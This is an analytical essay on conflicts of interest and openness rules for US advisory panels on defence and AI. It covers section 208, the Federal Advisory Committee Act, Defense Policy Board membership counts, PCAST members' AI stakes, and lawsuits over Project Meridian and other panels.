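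People who advise through a contract, such as JASON's members and RAND's analysts, are not government employees either. Purchasing rules require agencies to look for conflicts in the contractor as an organisation, such as when a firm helps to write a specification and then bids for the work. Federally funded research centres must avoid such conflicts and disclose their affairs to their sponsor. But the employer's own policy mostly governs an individual analyst's shares, and an analyst who breaks it may lose their job but does not commit the crime described below. Commissions that Congress creates to advise itself generally follow congressional ethics rules instead.

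### Interests

The main American rule is a criminal law, section 208 of Title 18 of the US Code. It bars executive branch employees, including special government employees, from taking part personally and substantially in a "particular matter" when they know they have a financial interest in it. Giving advice counts as taking part. The maximum prison term is one year, or five for a wilful breach, and a court can also impose a fine.

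The law treats some other people's interests as the adviser's own, so the list must cover the finances of the adviser's spouse, minor children and general business partners. It must also cover any organisation where the adviser is an officer, director, trustee or employee, or is negotiating for a job.

A careful check includes adult children, most past employers and the donors who fund an adviser's think tank, all of which Section 208 leaves out. Family ties can be hard to classify. The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported on James Woolsey, a member of the Defense Policy Board, and his wife Suzanne, a trustee of the Institute for Defense Analyses. During the invasion of Iraq, the institute assessed the operation for senior Pentagon officials. Section 208 would count any fee she earned as a trustee, but not the institute's own finances.

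An ethics office also has to update the list, because people change jobs. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* that Dan Driscoll became a senior counsellor at OpenAI two months after he resigned as US Army Secretary. Driscoll was an official, but an adviser could make the same move, and a check done only at appointment would miss it.

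Special government employees usually file confidential reports. A Pentagon spokesman told the Center for Public Integrity (2003), a non-profit news organisation, that an ethics office reviewed the Defense Policy Board's annual forms, but the public could not read them. Outsiders must rely on company filings, lobbying registers and biographies, so their counts of conflicts are usually minimums.

### Matching interests to questions

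A "particular matter" focuses on specific people or companies, or on a small identifiable group such as the makers of one product. Suppose an adviser owns $20,000 of shares in a listed missile company. If the panel considers whether to buy that company's missile, the adviser must withdraw, because shareholdings are exempt only up to $15,000 when a matter involves specific parties. If the panel considers a safety standard for all missile makers, the exemption covers up to $25,000 in any one affected company and $50,000 in total, so the adviser may be able to stay.

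If the panel considers whether the country should rely more on missiles and less on diplomacy, section 208 probably does not apply, however many shares the adviser owns. Yet the answer could be worth far more to the company than a single contract. The law is therefore weakest on the broad questions that strategy panels mostly discuss.

Diversified mutual funds are also exempt, and an ethics agreement on file with the Office of Government Ethics lets an appointee buy them without case-by-case approval. Special government employees on advisory committees may discuss rules for a whole industry they work in, provided the rules would not affect their employer differently from its competitors. This exemption covers their job but not any shares they own in the employer.

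An outsider needs to know a panel's agenda to match its members' interests to the questions it discusses. James Woolsey told the Wall Street Journal that the Defense Policy Board had never discussed a company he had ties to. This was the right sort of answer, but outsiders could not easily check it because the meetings were secret. The Center for Public Integrity obtained the agendas of three meetings. One included Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to collect and analyse data about Americans, for which private contractors did the research. An outsider with that agenda could look for those contractors among the members' interests.

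### Remedies

Excluding an adviser is best when their main interest coincides with the panel's main question. Recusal works when the conflict arises only occasionally, since an adviser who has to leave the room for half the agenda contributes little. An adviser can also sell the investment that creates the conflict. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became President Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025. According to Weiss (2025), he and his firm sold cryptocurrency holdings for more than $200 million, at least $85 million of which was his own.

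The official who appointed an employee can waive section 208 by finding that the employee's interest is too small to be likely to affect their integrity. The test is easier for special government employees on advisory committees, because the official can instead certify that the need for their services outweighs the potential for a conflict, even if the interest is large. The public can ask to see both kinds of waiver.

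The White House counsel gave Sacks a waiver in March 2025 that covered "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry", according to The Lever. Michigan Public (2025) reported that he and his firm still had more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics scholar, told Michigan Public that he had received "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous analysis. A spokeswoman for Sacks told *The New York Times* that he had followed the rules and that serving had cost him money. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, senators complained that nobody could verify the waiver's factual claims because his financial report was not public. Their complaint was fair, because a waiver is a judgement about the size of an interest, and the public needs to see the interest to tell whether that judgement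 was reasonable.

Disclosure is the weakest remedy on its own, as the coin jar experiment suggests, but the other remedies depend on it. A disclosure should name the company or donor and state the rough amount, because an official can learn almost nothing from "works in the defence sector".

### Balance

A panel can be one-sided even if no member has a conflict of interest. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires a fair balance of views, but balance is much harder to measure than a shareholding. The Center for Public Integrity quoted Brian Baird, then a member of Congress, who complained that officials chose panellists for loyalty or ideology and got "deliberately tainted information".

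One way to check a panel is to list the main positions on its question and name the member who would argue for each. The Defense Policy Board of 2026 does better on this test than a count of industry ties suggests. It includes Daniel McCarthy, a magazine editor who saw no reason for the United States to join Israel's 2025 war with Iran, and Rachel Bovard, a former aide to Senator Rand Paul. But four of its 15 members are fellows or alumni of one conservative body, the Claremont Institute.

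### The European Union's rule

The EU's AI Act relies more on excluding people with conflicts, because members of its scientific panel must be independent of AI providers. Article 68 also forbids them to take instructions from anyone and requires each to make a public declaration of interests. The AI Office must have procedures to prevent and manage conflicts.

A current executive of Google or OpenAI could sit on an American council but not on the European panel. The public can read European members' declarations of interests, while an American special government employee's report is usually confidential. The European rule keeps out the engineers who are building the most capable models, so the panel has to learn what they know in some other way. The rule may also miss some interests. A professor who owns shares in a chip company, or whose laboratory depends on a foundation worried about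 AI, is not obviously tied to a provider. Detecting such interests depends on the professor declaring them and on someone at the AI Office reading the declaration.

### Counting ties on defence panels

The Center for Public Integrity found that at least nine of the 30 members of the US Defense Policy Board in 2003 had ties to companies with more than $76 billion in defence contracts in 2001 and 2002. The centre said there was no evidence that a seat on the board gave a company a decisive advantage.

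The controversy centred on the chairman, Richard Perle, a leading advocate of invading Iraq. He was a paid adviser to Global Crossing, a bankrupt telecommunications company whose sale to foreign buyers needed approval from a committee that included the Secretary of Defense. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Consulting and Policy Overlap*, he was also a leading figure in a venture capital fund that sought defence and homeland security investments, and had access to top-secret intelligence through the board. Perle resigned as chairman on 27 March 2003 but stayed on the board. The Pentagon's inspector general cleared him that November, partly because he had worked too few days for some of the restrictions to apply.

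Later counts used other definitions. In 2010 *USA Today* used a clear and fairly narrow one when it found that 11 of the 20 members of a panel reviewing the Pentagon's four-year plan were employees, consultants or directors of contractors with a stake in the plan (UPI, 2010).

The Strategic Posture Commission, which Congress set up to advise on nuclear strategy, reported in October 2023 that the United States should prepare to face two nuclear equals, Russia and China. The Guardian and Responsible Statecraft found that nine of the commission's 12 members had ties to the weapons industry. Their article, reprinted by the Taipei Times, describes eight of the nine. Two worked directly with contractors; one of them, Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, was a director of strategic programmes at Westinghouse Government Services. Three worked for law, consulting or lobbying firms with clients in the industry, and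 three were at think tanks that took contractors' money.

The commission's vice-chairman, former senator Jon Kyl, had registered as a lobbyist for Northrop Grumman in 2017. The commission recommended buying more of Northrop's B-21 bombers, which cost nearly $700 million each. It did not mention its members' ties in its report or at its public events. Its executive director replied that members had been taught congressional ethics rules and had to obey them, but did not respond to a request for a copy.

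Leonor Tomero, a member of the commission, had potential conflicts of interest in opposite directions. In September 2023, a month before the commission's report appeared, she joined a lobbying firm with military clients. The firm's president said no client had tried to influence the commission. Tomero was also on the board of the Council for a Livable World, which wants to eliminate nuclear weapons. A count of industry ties includes her job but omits the board seat, though either could affect a member's advice on bombers.

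Responsible Statecraft's *Half of new Pentagon advisory board works for military industry* found that at least eight of the 15 members Pete Hegseth appointed to the Defense Policy Board in June 2026 had close ties to the defence industry or foreign governments. The evidence does not fully support the headline. Theo Wold works for Palantir, which sells software to the Pentagon, and Marc Andreessen's investment firm backs several military start-ups. But the eight also include Mike Garcia, a former executive of the missile maker Raytheon, and Norm Coleman, a lobbyist for Saudi Arabia. Three more work at consulting firms that deal with defence or national security, and the article does not name any military company that the eighth, the investor Blake Masters, currently works for or invests in.

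The last column of the table uses the same narrow definition for all four panels, counting only members who worked for, advised, directed or invested in a profit-making company with Pentagon contracts at the time. These figures rely on the published descriptions, so they too are minimums.

| Panel | Source of count | Published count | What counted as a tie | Narrow count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Policy Board, 2003 | Center for Public Integrity | 9 of 30 (30%) | Jobs, board seats, trusteeships and lobbying for bodies with Pentagon contracts | 7 (23%) |
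| Defence review panel, 2010 | *USA Today*, in UPI | 11 of 20 (55%) | Jobs, consultancies and board seats with contractors | 11 (55%) |
| Strategic Posture Commission, 2023 | The Guardian and Responsible Statecraft, in the Taipei Times | 9 of 12 (75%) | Also jobs at firms with contractor clients or think tanks with contractor donors | 2 (17%) |
| Defense Policy Board, 2026 | Responsible Statecraft | 8 of 15 (53%) | Also past jobs and work for foreign governments | 2 (13%) |

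The 2026 board looks much more conflicted than the 2003 board by the published counts, but less so by the narrow definition. The narrow count for 2003 leaves out James Schlesinger, who chaired the trustees of the non-profit MITRE, and Christopher Williams, who worked for a lobbying firm that represented Boeing and Northrop Grumman and lobbied for both companies himself. Williams, who is also on the 2026 board, is an example of what a narrow definition can miss, because the firm took on both companies after he joined it, while he was advising the Pentagon.

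Checking a panel's ties to one company can reveal more than a broad count of its members' industry ties. In December 2003 the Financial Times found that Boeing had developed ties with at least six members of the Defense Policy Board while it sought an $18 billion Air Force contract, according to Democracy Now!'s *Boeing's Close Ties With the Defense Policy Board Revealed* (2003). An official deciding on that contract could have used this count directly.

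### The President's science council and AI risk

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology has the clearest overlap between its members' interests and the question it has been asked. According to NDTV, the White House's AI task force wants the council to report on risks including cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability".

R&D World (2026) concluded that the only thing all 13 of the council's first members had in common was a stake in AI. Its evidence is strong for nine of them. Seven lead or have led companies that earn money directly from AI, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which had revenue of $216 billion in its last financial year, nearly 90% of it from data centres and AI. Andreessen and Fred Ehrsam invest in AI companies. Two more, Jacob DeWitte and Bob Mumgaard, run energy companies that hope to power data centres, which makes 11 of the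 13.

The evidence on the remaining two is weaker. David Friedberg runs an investment firm specialising in agriculture and biotechnology. *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026), by the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence, notes that many companies in the firm's portfolio make heavy use of AI. John Martinis, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, co-founded a quantum computing company, which may benefit from enthusiasm for AI but is not an AI business. So 13 of 13 is right if any likely gain from an AI boom counts as a stake, but the count is closer to nine if it includes only members whose own companies or investment funds are in the AI business.

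Even nine members are too many to recuse. If they all withdrew, only Friedberg, Martinis and the two energy executives would be left to write the report. If the president filled the 11 seats left open in March with people who had no stake in AI, the new members would still be a minority of the panel.

The members also have business ties with one another. Oracle has two seats. DeWitte's company, Oklo, has agreed to supply nuclear power to Meta, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, is also on the council. Friedberg presents a podcast with Sacks, the council's co-chair. Sacks is also an outside participant in the task force, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, so he belongs to both the group that asked for the report and the group that will write it.

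Members of earlier councils were special government employees. If the present members are too, section 208 applies to them, but it covers only "particular matters", and a general report on AI risk may be too broad to count as one. The council could therefore comply with the law while nearly all the members who wrote the report had money in the industry they were assessing. A recommendation about the handful of companies that build the most capable models would be more likely to count as a particular matter.

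The council also has fewer university scientists than it did in Trump's first term. Taylor found that they made up eight of the 15 people who served on it in that term, compared with one of 13 in March 2026. Under President Joe Biden, 20 of the 30 members belonged to the National Academies, according to R&D World. Deborah Stine, who worked for the council under President Barack Obama, pointed out that such councils typically reflect the president's priorities. A panel chosen to advise on how to win a technological race is badly suited to judging how dangerous the race is, even though a president may reasonably want advice on winning.

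As far as the public record shows, the council's report had not appeared by 5 December 2026. A White House account of a task force meeting on 3 December, reported by CNA, covered the companies' safety commitments and did not mention the report. It is too early to call the report late, because the task force's own 120-day deadline (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*) runs into February 2027, and its charter allows an extension. But the council has been slow before. Its first recommendations were due within 90 days of the appointments in March, yet the White House's list of science office releases from May to 9 October includes no report by the council.

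### Eric Schmidt's AI investments

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. The commission published its final report in March 2021. In October 2022, CNBC's Eamon Javers reported that Schmidt and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he was chairman. Schmidt made some of them himself, and venture capital firms that he or his family foundation had helped finance made many of the others.

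The commission recommended that the government double its spending on non-defence AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. As with the science council, the recommendation did not single out a company. The spending would probably help AI companies in general, but its connection to any one of Schmidt's start-ups is loose. CNBC found no sign that he had broken any rules, and his spokesperson said he had followed them all.

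Schmidt would still have failed a stricter check, because he kept investing in the field the commission was studying while he led it. A member can sell old investments, or at least stop making new ones, for the two or three years that a commission lasts. The public could not see a list of his investments at the time, and the commission opened its meetings and records only after a lawsuit forced it to.

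### Safety organisations and their donors

Safety organisations should face the same check as companies, even though they mean to reduce risk. In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying AI policy fellows who worked in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Horizon had started the year before with nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

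That December, Bordelon reported that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy during the year for work on subjects including AI and biological security. RAND staff had also helped draft Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government.

Critics said that this money had steered American policy towards speculative catastrophes and away from harms that AI was already causing, such as discrimination. Some also suspected self-interest, because Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic and strict licensing might protect established AI companies from new competitors.

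Horizon replied that it did not tell its fellows what to argue, and RAND defended the independence of its research. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had told staff that the National Security Council and two departments were worried about catastrophic risks and had asked RAND for analyses.

The evidence for influence is fairly good, because RAND's staff worked on the text of the order. But the money may not have changed the policy, since officials who were already worried may have sought out RAND because it studied what worried them. The evidence for self-interest is weaker, because a donor who wanted to make money could have found easier ways than paying for fellowships. Still, Open Philanthropy did help decide which experts had the time and salary to help when officials asked.

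The legal check would miss most of this. Section 208 covers a fellow on loan to a federal agency, but not one in a senator's office or RAND's analysts, who are contractors. Even where it applies, the section covers the finances of the fellow's employer but not the shares of the donor who funds the employer. The sensible remedies are therefore voluntary. An office can name the original donor when it announces a fellow, keep the fellow away from questions about companies in which the donor has invested, and take advice from someone with different funding. It should do the same with fellows paid by industry. Politico reported in December 2023 that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and other companies were helping to pay for AI fellows in Congress.

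Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving that November, is still one of the largest funders of work on AI risk. Its opponents are also well funded. According to the Revolving Door Project, Andreessen gave $12.5 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a campaign fund that supports the AI industry. That money pays for election campaigns, so it is not directly comparable to grants for advisers. But Andreessen also sits on both the science council and the Defense Policy Board, and the donors to AI safety had no comparable seats on either in 2026.

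### Do the best experts always have ties?

Governments usually defend conflicted panels by saying that the people who know most about a technology have worked in it. During the Perle affair, The Nation's *Richard Perle's Corporate Adventures* pointed out that a strict ethical threshold would remove almost a third of the Defense Policy Board. Even that loss would have been tolerable, because 21 members would have remained, including Henry Kissinger and several other former senior officials.

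The defence of including industry members is stronger for AI, because companies do not publish everything they know about their newest models, and a panel without anyone from the industry could easily worry about the wrong things. But this is not a reason to fill the seats with chief executives. Taylor notes that in Trump's first term, five of the council's seven industry members were heads of research or chief technology officers. People in those jobs also have ties to their companies, but they are closer to the technical work and usually own less of the company.

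A panel can also learn from a company's engineers without making them members. It can question them as witnesses, ask for documents, and then write its recommendations without their involvement. This works well when its members understand the subject well enough to notice an evasive answer, as JASON's physicists could with the army's rail gun. It works less well when a few companies employ nearly all the specialists, as in some areas of AI. The best choice may then be to appoint some of these specialists alongside academics and critics, and to keep them from drafting the passages that affect their employers.

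An agency that wants a waiver for an expert it considers indispensable should be able to show that it looked for someone else. In the certificate for a committee member, the agency has to weigh its need for that person against the conflict, and the need is hard to judge without knowing who else was available. A short list of the other candidates, with the reasons for rejecting them, would let an outsider test the agency's claim that it needs this expert.

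## What must be open and what may stay secret

Outsiders can check a panel for conflicts of interest only if they know who belongs to it and what it discusses. In the United States, their access to this information depends more on the panel's legal form than on how sensitive its subject is. A chartered Pentagon board has to announce even a secret meeting about a missile range, while a group working under contract can write an unclassified report on crops without the public ever seeing it.

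### Four questions about an American panel

The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) covers a panel only if the government set it up or "utilizes" it, it has members from outside the government, and it gives advice as a group. A panel that meets all three conditions may still be able to close some meetings and withhold some papers under an exemption for secrets.

A statute, an order or a minister's memo usually shows who established a panel. The word "utilized" has been harder to interpret. In *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989), the Supreme Court rejected the literal reading, under which the word covers any group whose advice an official takes. The Justice Department had for years asked a committee of the American Bar Association, the main lawyers' organisation, to rate possible federal judges in confidence. Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority that Congress could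 not have meant the word literally, because the law would then apply to a president who asked a civil rights organisation about an appointment. He concluded that Congress had added it to cover panels that semi-public bodies, such as the National Academy of Sciences, formed for the government. Three other justices thought the department had plainly used the committee in the ordinary sense. They agreed with the result only because they believed Congress could not regulate how a president gets advice on choosing judges.

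In 1994 the federal appeals court in Washington, which hears many of these cases, held that an agency "utilizes" a panel only if it comes close to managing or controlling it. As a result, the law may be harder to apply to advisers who dominate an agency than to advisers whom the agency dominates. In 2018 government lawyers defended three associates of President Trump who had helped to steer the Department of Veterans Affairs from his Florida club. According to Common Dreams' *Trump Administration Defends Legality of VA Shadow Rulers* (2018), the lawyers argued that the law did not apply because the men had influenced the department but the department had not controlled them. A judge dismissed the case, but the appeals court revived it in 2021.

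A panel is exempt from the law if all its members are full-time or permanent part-time federal employees. Someone an agency hires for a few days a year is neither, so one such member can bring a panel under the law.

In a 1993 case about Hillary Clinton's health care task force, the appeals court held that a panel gives advice as a group only if it has an organised structure, a fixed membership and a specific purpose. An official who telephones ten experts for their individual opinions has not created a committee. Federal regulations also exempt groups that meet only to exchange facts or information.

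FACA does not apply to committees of the Central Intelligence Agency or the Federal Reserve, and the Director of National Intelligence can exempt others for national security reasons. Any other agency that wants to close a meeting must give a written reason from a list in another law, such as the need to protect classified information or trade secrets. Even if its meetings are closed, the committee needs a charter, a balanced membership and public notice of its meetings. It must also publish a summary of its closed work at least once a year.

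The Pentagon's new Science, Technology, and Innovation Board followed these rules for its meeting about Kwajalein Atoll in May 2026. The Federal Register published the notice on 13 April, 29 days before the meeting; the law requires 15. The notice gave the place, the agenda and the name of the responsible officer, and invited the public to send written statements. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering closed all three days, saying that secret and unclassified material were too "intertwined" to discuss separately. This claim is plausible for the performance of a missile range, but less so for the condition of its housing or its running costs. Outsiders cannot test it because the evidence for it is also secret.

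### Ways around the law

The most useful way for an agency to keep a panel outside FACA is to hire a contractor to form it. In 1990 the appeals court held that the Food and Drug Administration had neither established nor utilized a panel of food safety experts that a scientific federation had assembled under contract for the agency. In 1999 it reached the same conclusion about a panel on benzene that a contractor had convened for the Environmental Protection Agency, even though the agency had a say in who sat on it. JASON, which works through MITRE's contract, also operates outside FACA.

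A contractor that picks its own experts can be more independent of the agency than a committee the agency appoints. But the contractor does not have to balance the panel or announce its meetings. When the appeals court ruled in 1997 that FACA covered National Academy committees, Congress exempted them within months but imposed lighter duties in return. The academy has to publish the names of proposed members, invite comments on them and open the meetings at which a committee gathers evidence, none of which Congress has ever required of ordinary contractors.

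An agency can also let outsiders such as lobbyists attend a meeting without giving them a vote, though one of them may still be the most persuasive person there. The appeals court held in 2005 that Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force was a group of federal officials, even if others attended its meetings, because only the officials could vote on or veto its decisions.

A third way to avoid meeting in public is to use subcommittees. They often do most of the research and drafting before the full committee discusses their proposals in public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, sued over this practice at an official committee on drones. In *EPIC v Drone Advisory Committee* (2018), government lawyers asked the court to dismiss EPIC's claims to the meetings and records of the committee's subgroups, and the appeals court sided with the government in 2021.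 The Department of War's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board Charter* limits the practice a little, since a subcommittee that contains a majority of the board's members may have to follow the same rules on notice and openness as the board.

FACA is also hard to enforce because it sets no penalties and does not clearly give anyone the right to sue. Plaintiffs therefore usually rely on other statutes, which have their own gaps. Government lawyers raised the lack of a clear right to sue in 2025, when several groups claimed that Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, set up to cut federal spending, was an advisory committee. The lawyers also argued that the plaintiffs had not identified a fixed membership or any advice given as a group, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Public Citizen, Inc. v. Trump*.

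### The AI commission

In its first year, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, held dozens of meetings, all closed to the public, and received more than 100 briefings. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked for the commission's records and for access to its meetings, and sued that September.

The government first argued that the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request existing records from an agency, did not apply because the commission was not an "agency". Judge Trevor McFadden rejected the argument on 3 December 2019, because Congress had described the commission as an establishment in the executive branch and FOIA covers such establishments. Congress had also exempted a different body from FOIA in the same act, so it could have exempted the commission if it had wanted to.

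The government then argued the reverse, that an agency could not also be an advisory committee. McFadden held in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2020), issued on 1 June, that the commission had to obey both laws. FOIA required it to release old records on request, and FACA required it to announce future meetings and publish its papers as it worked. He dismissed EPIC's claims under a third law, the Administrative Procedure Act, because that law defines an agency more narrowly and the commission could not make binding decisions. But he ordered the commission to give notice of its meetings, open them to the public and make its records available.

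The commission released at least 14 batches of records between January 2020 and February 2021, the first of which contained 105 pages. Later batches included working group papers, a draft of the commission's preliminary report and emails from members who ran or worked for Oracle, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. One email exchange was about a footnote criticising European privacy law, but the commission had removed the correspondents' names. The records also showed that Schmidt had filed a 38-page ethics form.

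The commission held public meetings only after it had worked in private for more than a year and written its interim report. It approved its final report on 1 March 2021. The report recommended risk assessments and an independent auditor for government AI systems. It did not recommend the binding limits on AI that EPIC wanted or a ban on autonomous weapons. The public meetings gave critics a hearing, but it is hard to find a recommendation that changed as a result.

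### The climate working group

The case over the Energy Department's climate working group is the best recent test of what a court will do after a panel has broken the law, though the group had nothing to do with weapons. The department set up the group in March 2025 with five members known for their scepticism about mainstream climate science, and they delivered a report in May. The Environmental Protection Agency then cited the report in a proposal to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which is the basis for federal limits on emissions.

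The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued on 12 August. The department replied that the group had met only to exchange facts or information. It also told the court in September that there was nothing left to decide because it had disbanded the group.

Judge William Young rejected the claimed exemption on 17 September. He found that the report's conclusion went well beyond a review of the literature and recommended a new approach to climate policy. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Secret Group That Wrote “Climate Science Report” is Not Exempt* (2025) quotes him as writing that to suggest otherwise "borders on sophistry". But he refused to issue an injunction. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*, he reasoned that the plaintiffs had already been able to comment on the report and could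 challenge any final rule that relied on it.

In December the government stopped contesting the claim that it had broken the law, and Young ordered it to hand over the group's records (Clark, 2025, *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*). The two sides then argued about what the government could remove from them. In January 2026 Young ordered it to disclose some records it had withheld as internal deliberation, and the names of federal employees who had commented on the draft. He thought the public had a strong interest in the names because it had been shut out of the process. Naming them was hard on the employees, who had probably not chosen to work in secret.

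On 30 January Young declared that FACA had applied to the group. He also found that the disclosures had remedied the harm to the plaintiffs, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*. TribLive's *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* reported that the Energy Department said it was pleased he had not stopped it from using the report or keeping it online. An agency that ignores FACA may therefore have to publish its emails but can still use the advice it received.

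Courts sometimes go further. In the 2020 case brought by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a judge in Washington found that a presidential commission on policing had violated FACA, partly because its members all came from law enforcement. He stopped its work until it complied, and later let the Justice Department release the report only with a notice of the violation. The main difference was that this commission had not yet published its report.

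### Project Meridian

Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced Project Meridian, a 120-day study of future warfare, on 30 September 2026. He named three leaders: Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX; Palmer Luckey, a co-founder of the weapons company Anduril; and Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House of Representatives. They are to identify the weapons and technologies that American forces will need over the next 10 to 20 years. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, oversees the project, and MITRE runs it day to day. Its findings are due by 28 January 2027 in a public report of up to 30 pages with secret annexes, according to El Cronista's *Weapons wish list* (2026).

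SpaceX has won more than $8 billion in Pentagon contracts this year, and Anduril won a $2 billion navy contract within days of the announcement (Common Dreams, 2026). When reporters asked in October about conflicts of interest, the Pentagon replied that MITRE was "responsible for the analysis and recommendations" and would apply safeguards. The Pentagon did not disclose whether Musk and Luckey were government employees or contractors, according to WXXI News' *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries* (2026). A former Pentagon official told the same reporters they were less worried, because many groups study future warfare and a recommendation is still far from becoming a contract.

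The watchdog groups Public Citizen, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) and Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) sued the Pentagon on 2 November. Their *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the Pentagon created an advisory committee and ignored nearly all the rules: it filed no charter, announced no meetings, published no records and gave no written reason for meeting in private. The groups say that 19 of the 21 members come from the private sector and that none is likely to stress the dangers of relying on AI in war. They want the court to cancel Hegseth's memo, stop the panel until it complies, release its records and bar the Pentagon from using its advice in the meantime.

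A Pentagon official told reporters that the department does not comment on litigation, according to MeriTalk's *Watchdogs Sue Pentagon to Halt Project Meridian Until Legal Compliance* (2026), so its October statement about MITRE is the best guide to its likely defence. The statement suggests the Pentagon will argue that a contractor is doing the study and the famous participants are only contributing ideas. MITRE has similarly said that outside experts will meet regularly to "inform" its recommendations. Scott Amey of POGO rejected this account in Federal News Network's *Pentagon sued over its Project Meridian advisory committee* (2026), saying that Hegseth's memo does not describe a "contractor-like service".

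Amey has the stronger argument about who set up the panel. In the food safety and benzene cases, the contractor formed the panel. Here Hegseth commissioned the study himself, named its leaders publicly and asked for the result. The Pentagon also published a photograph of what it called the first meeting of the project's full board, on 1 October, according to Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says*. The term "full board" suggests a fixed membership.

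The government's better argument is that the members do not advise as a group. If MITRE's staff write the recommendations and the members never vote on them, the government can argue that a contractor consulted the members as individuals. The emails and meeting notes would show whether that is true, so both sides have been arguing about them.

On 16 November the plaintiffs asked for a quick ruling on the whole case and an order to preserve the records. The Pentagon argued that no order was necessary because it had already promised to keep the records. Judge Amy Berman Jackson disagreed on 23 November. She described the project's work as "entirely opaque and closed to the public" and noted that nobody had told the court how long MITRE keeps its documents. According to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026), her order covers emails, text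 messages, drafts, recordings and submissions from the public, but does not require the Pentagon to release any of them. As of 5 December, this was the latest ruling on the public record, and Jackson had not yet decided whether FACA applies.

The timing matters because the project is so short.

| Body | Lawsuit | Ruling that FACA applied | Final advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI commission | 27 September 2019 | 1 June 2020 | March 2021 |
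| Climate working group | 12 August 2025 | 17 September 2025 | May 2025 |
| Project Meridian | 2 November 2026 | Undecided on 5 December 2026 | Due 28 January 2027 |

The climate case took 36 days to reach its main ruling and 171 to reach judgment. At the same pace, the Meridian plaintiffs would get a ruling on FACA in early December but no final judgment until late April, about twelve weeks after Hegseth is due to get the report. If Jackson rules before the end of January that FACA applies, she can still stop the panel, as the judge did with the policing commission. After that, she may be able to do little more than open the files.

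Hegseth could have avoided this dispute by giving the same question to the Science, Technology, and Innovation Board, which Michael's office also sponsors. That board has a charter, two standing subcommittees and a procedure for closing meetings to the public when they cover secret material. Its members serve as special government employees, so the criminal law on conflicts of interest would have applied to them.

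### An unclassified report that stayed closed

Even when FACA does not apply, a journalist can request an agency's copy of outside advice under FOIA. In August 2018, Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists used FOIA to ask the Department of Agriculture for *New Techniques for Evaluating Crop Production*, a report that JASON had written for it in 2016. Aftergood later wrote that the report was unclassified.

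USDA (2019) found the 133-page report and refused to release any of it. FOIA exempts memos within and between agencies, which protects advice that officials receive before they settle a policy. Courts have extended the exemption to consultants whom an agency asks for advice, reasoning that they do the work of its staff. The department said that releasing JASON's recommendations could inhibit frank discussion among its employees and confuse the public about its policies.

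This was a weak case for secrecy. The exemption generally protects opinions and recommendations but not the facts behind them, and a technical report of that length must contain many facts. Publishing JASON's views on methods for measuring crops is also unlikely to make its members less candid. Aftergood's appeal was still pending in April 2019.

The Supreme Court limited the protection for consultants in 2001. It held that the exemption did not cover papers Native American tribes sent to the Interior Department about scarce water, because the tribes were arguing for their own share. The same reasoning might help someone who requests the papers of Project Meridian, since two of its leaders run companies that sell weapons or military satellites.

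An expert can't assume that an unclassified report will reach the public, because its sponsor can keep it private by calling it advice. Agencies have less room to use this exemption for the papers of a committee under FACA, as the Energy Department found in January 2026.

### Clearances and review before publication

Before receiving a clearance to see classified information, experts sign a lifelong agreement not to disclose secrets without permission. Even with a clearance, they can see a particular file only if an official decides they need it for their work. An adviser with a top-secret clearance may therefore give advice without having seen the most important document.

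An adviser who loses a clearance has little chance of winning it back in court, because the Supreme Court held in 1988 that judges should generally not second-guess the executive's decisions about whom to trust with secrets. The best-known adviser to lose a clearance is Robert Oppenheimer, who lost his in June 1954 after he had opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. His clearance was due to expire the next day, so revoking it did more to discredit him than to protect secrets.

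People who have had access to the most sensitive intelligence must also submit related writing to the government before they publish it. Reviewers mark what they want to remove, and the author can negotiate, appeal or sue. The penalty for skipping the review can be severe even if the author reveals no classified information. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it. The government did not claim that the book contained classified information, but in 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take all his earnings from it.

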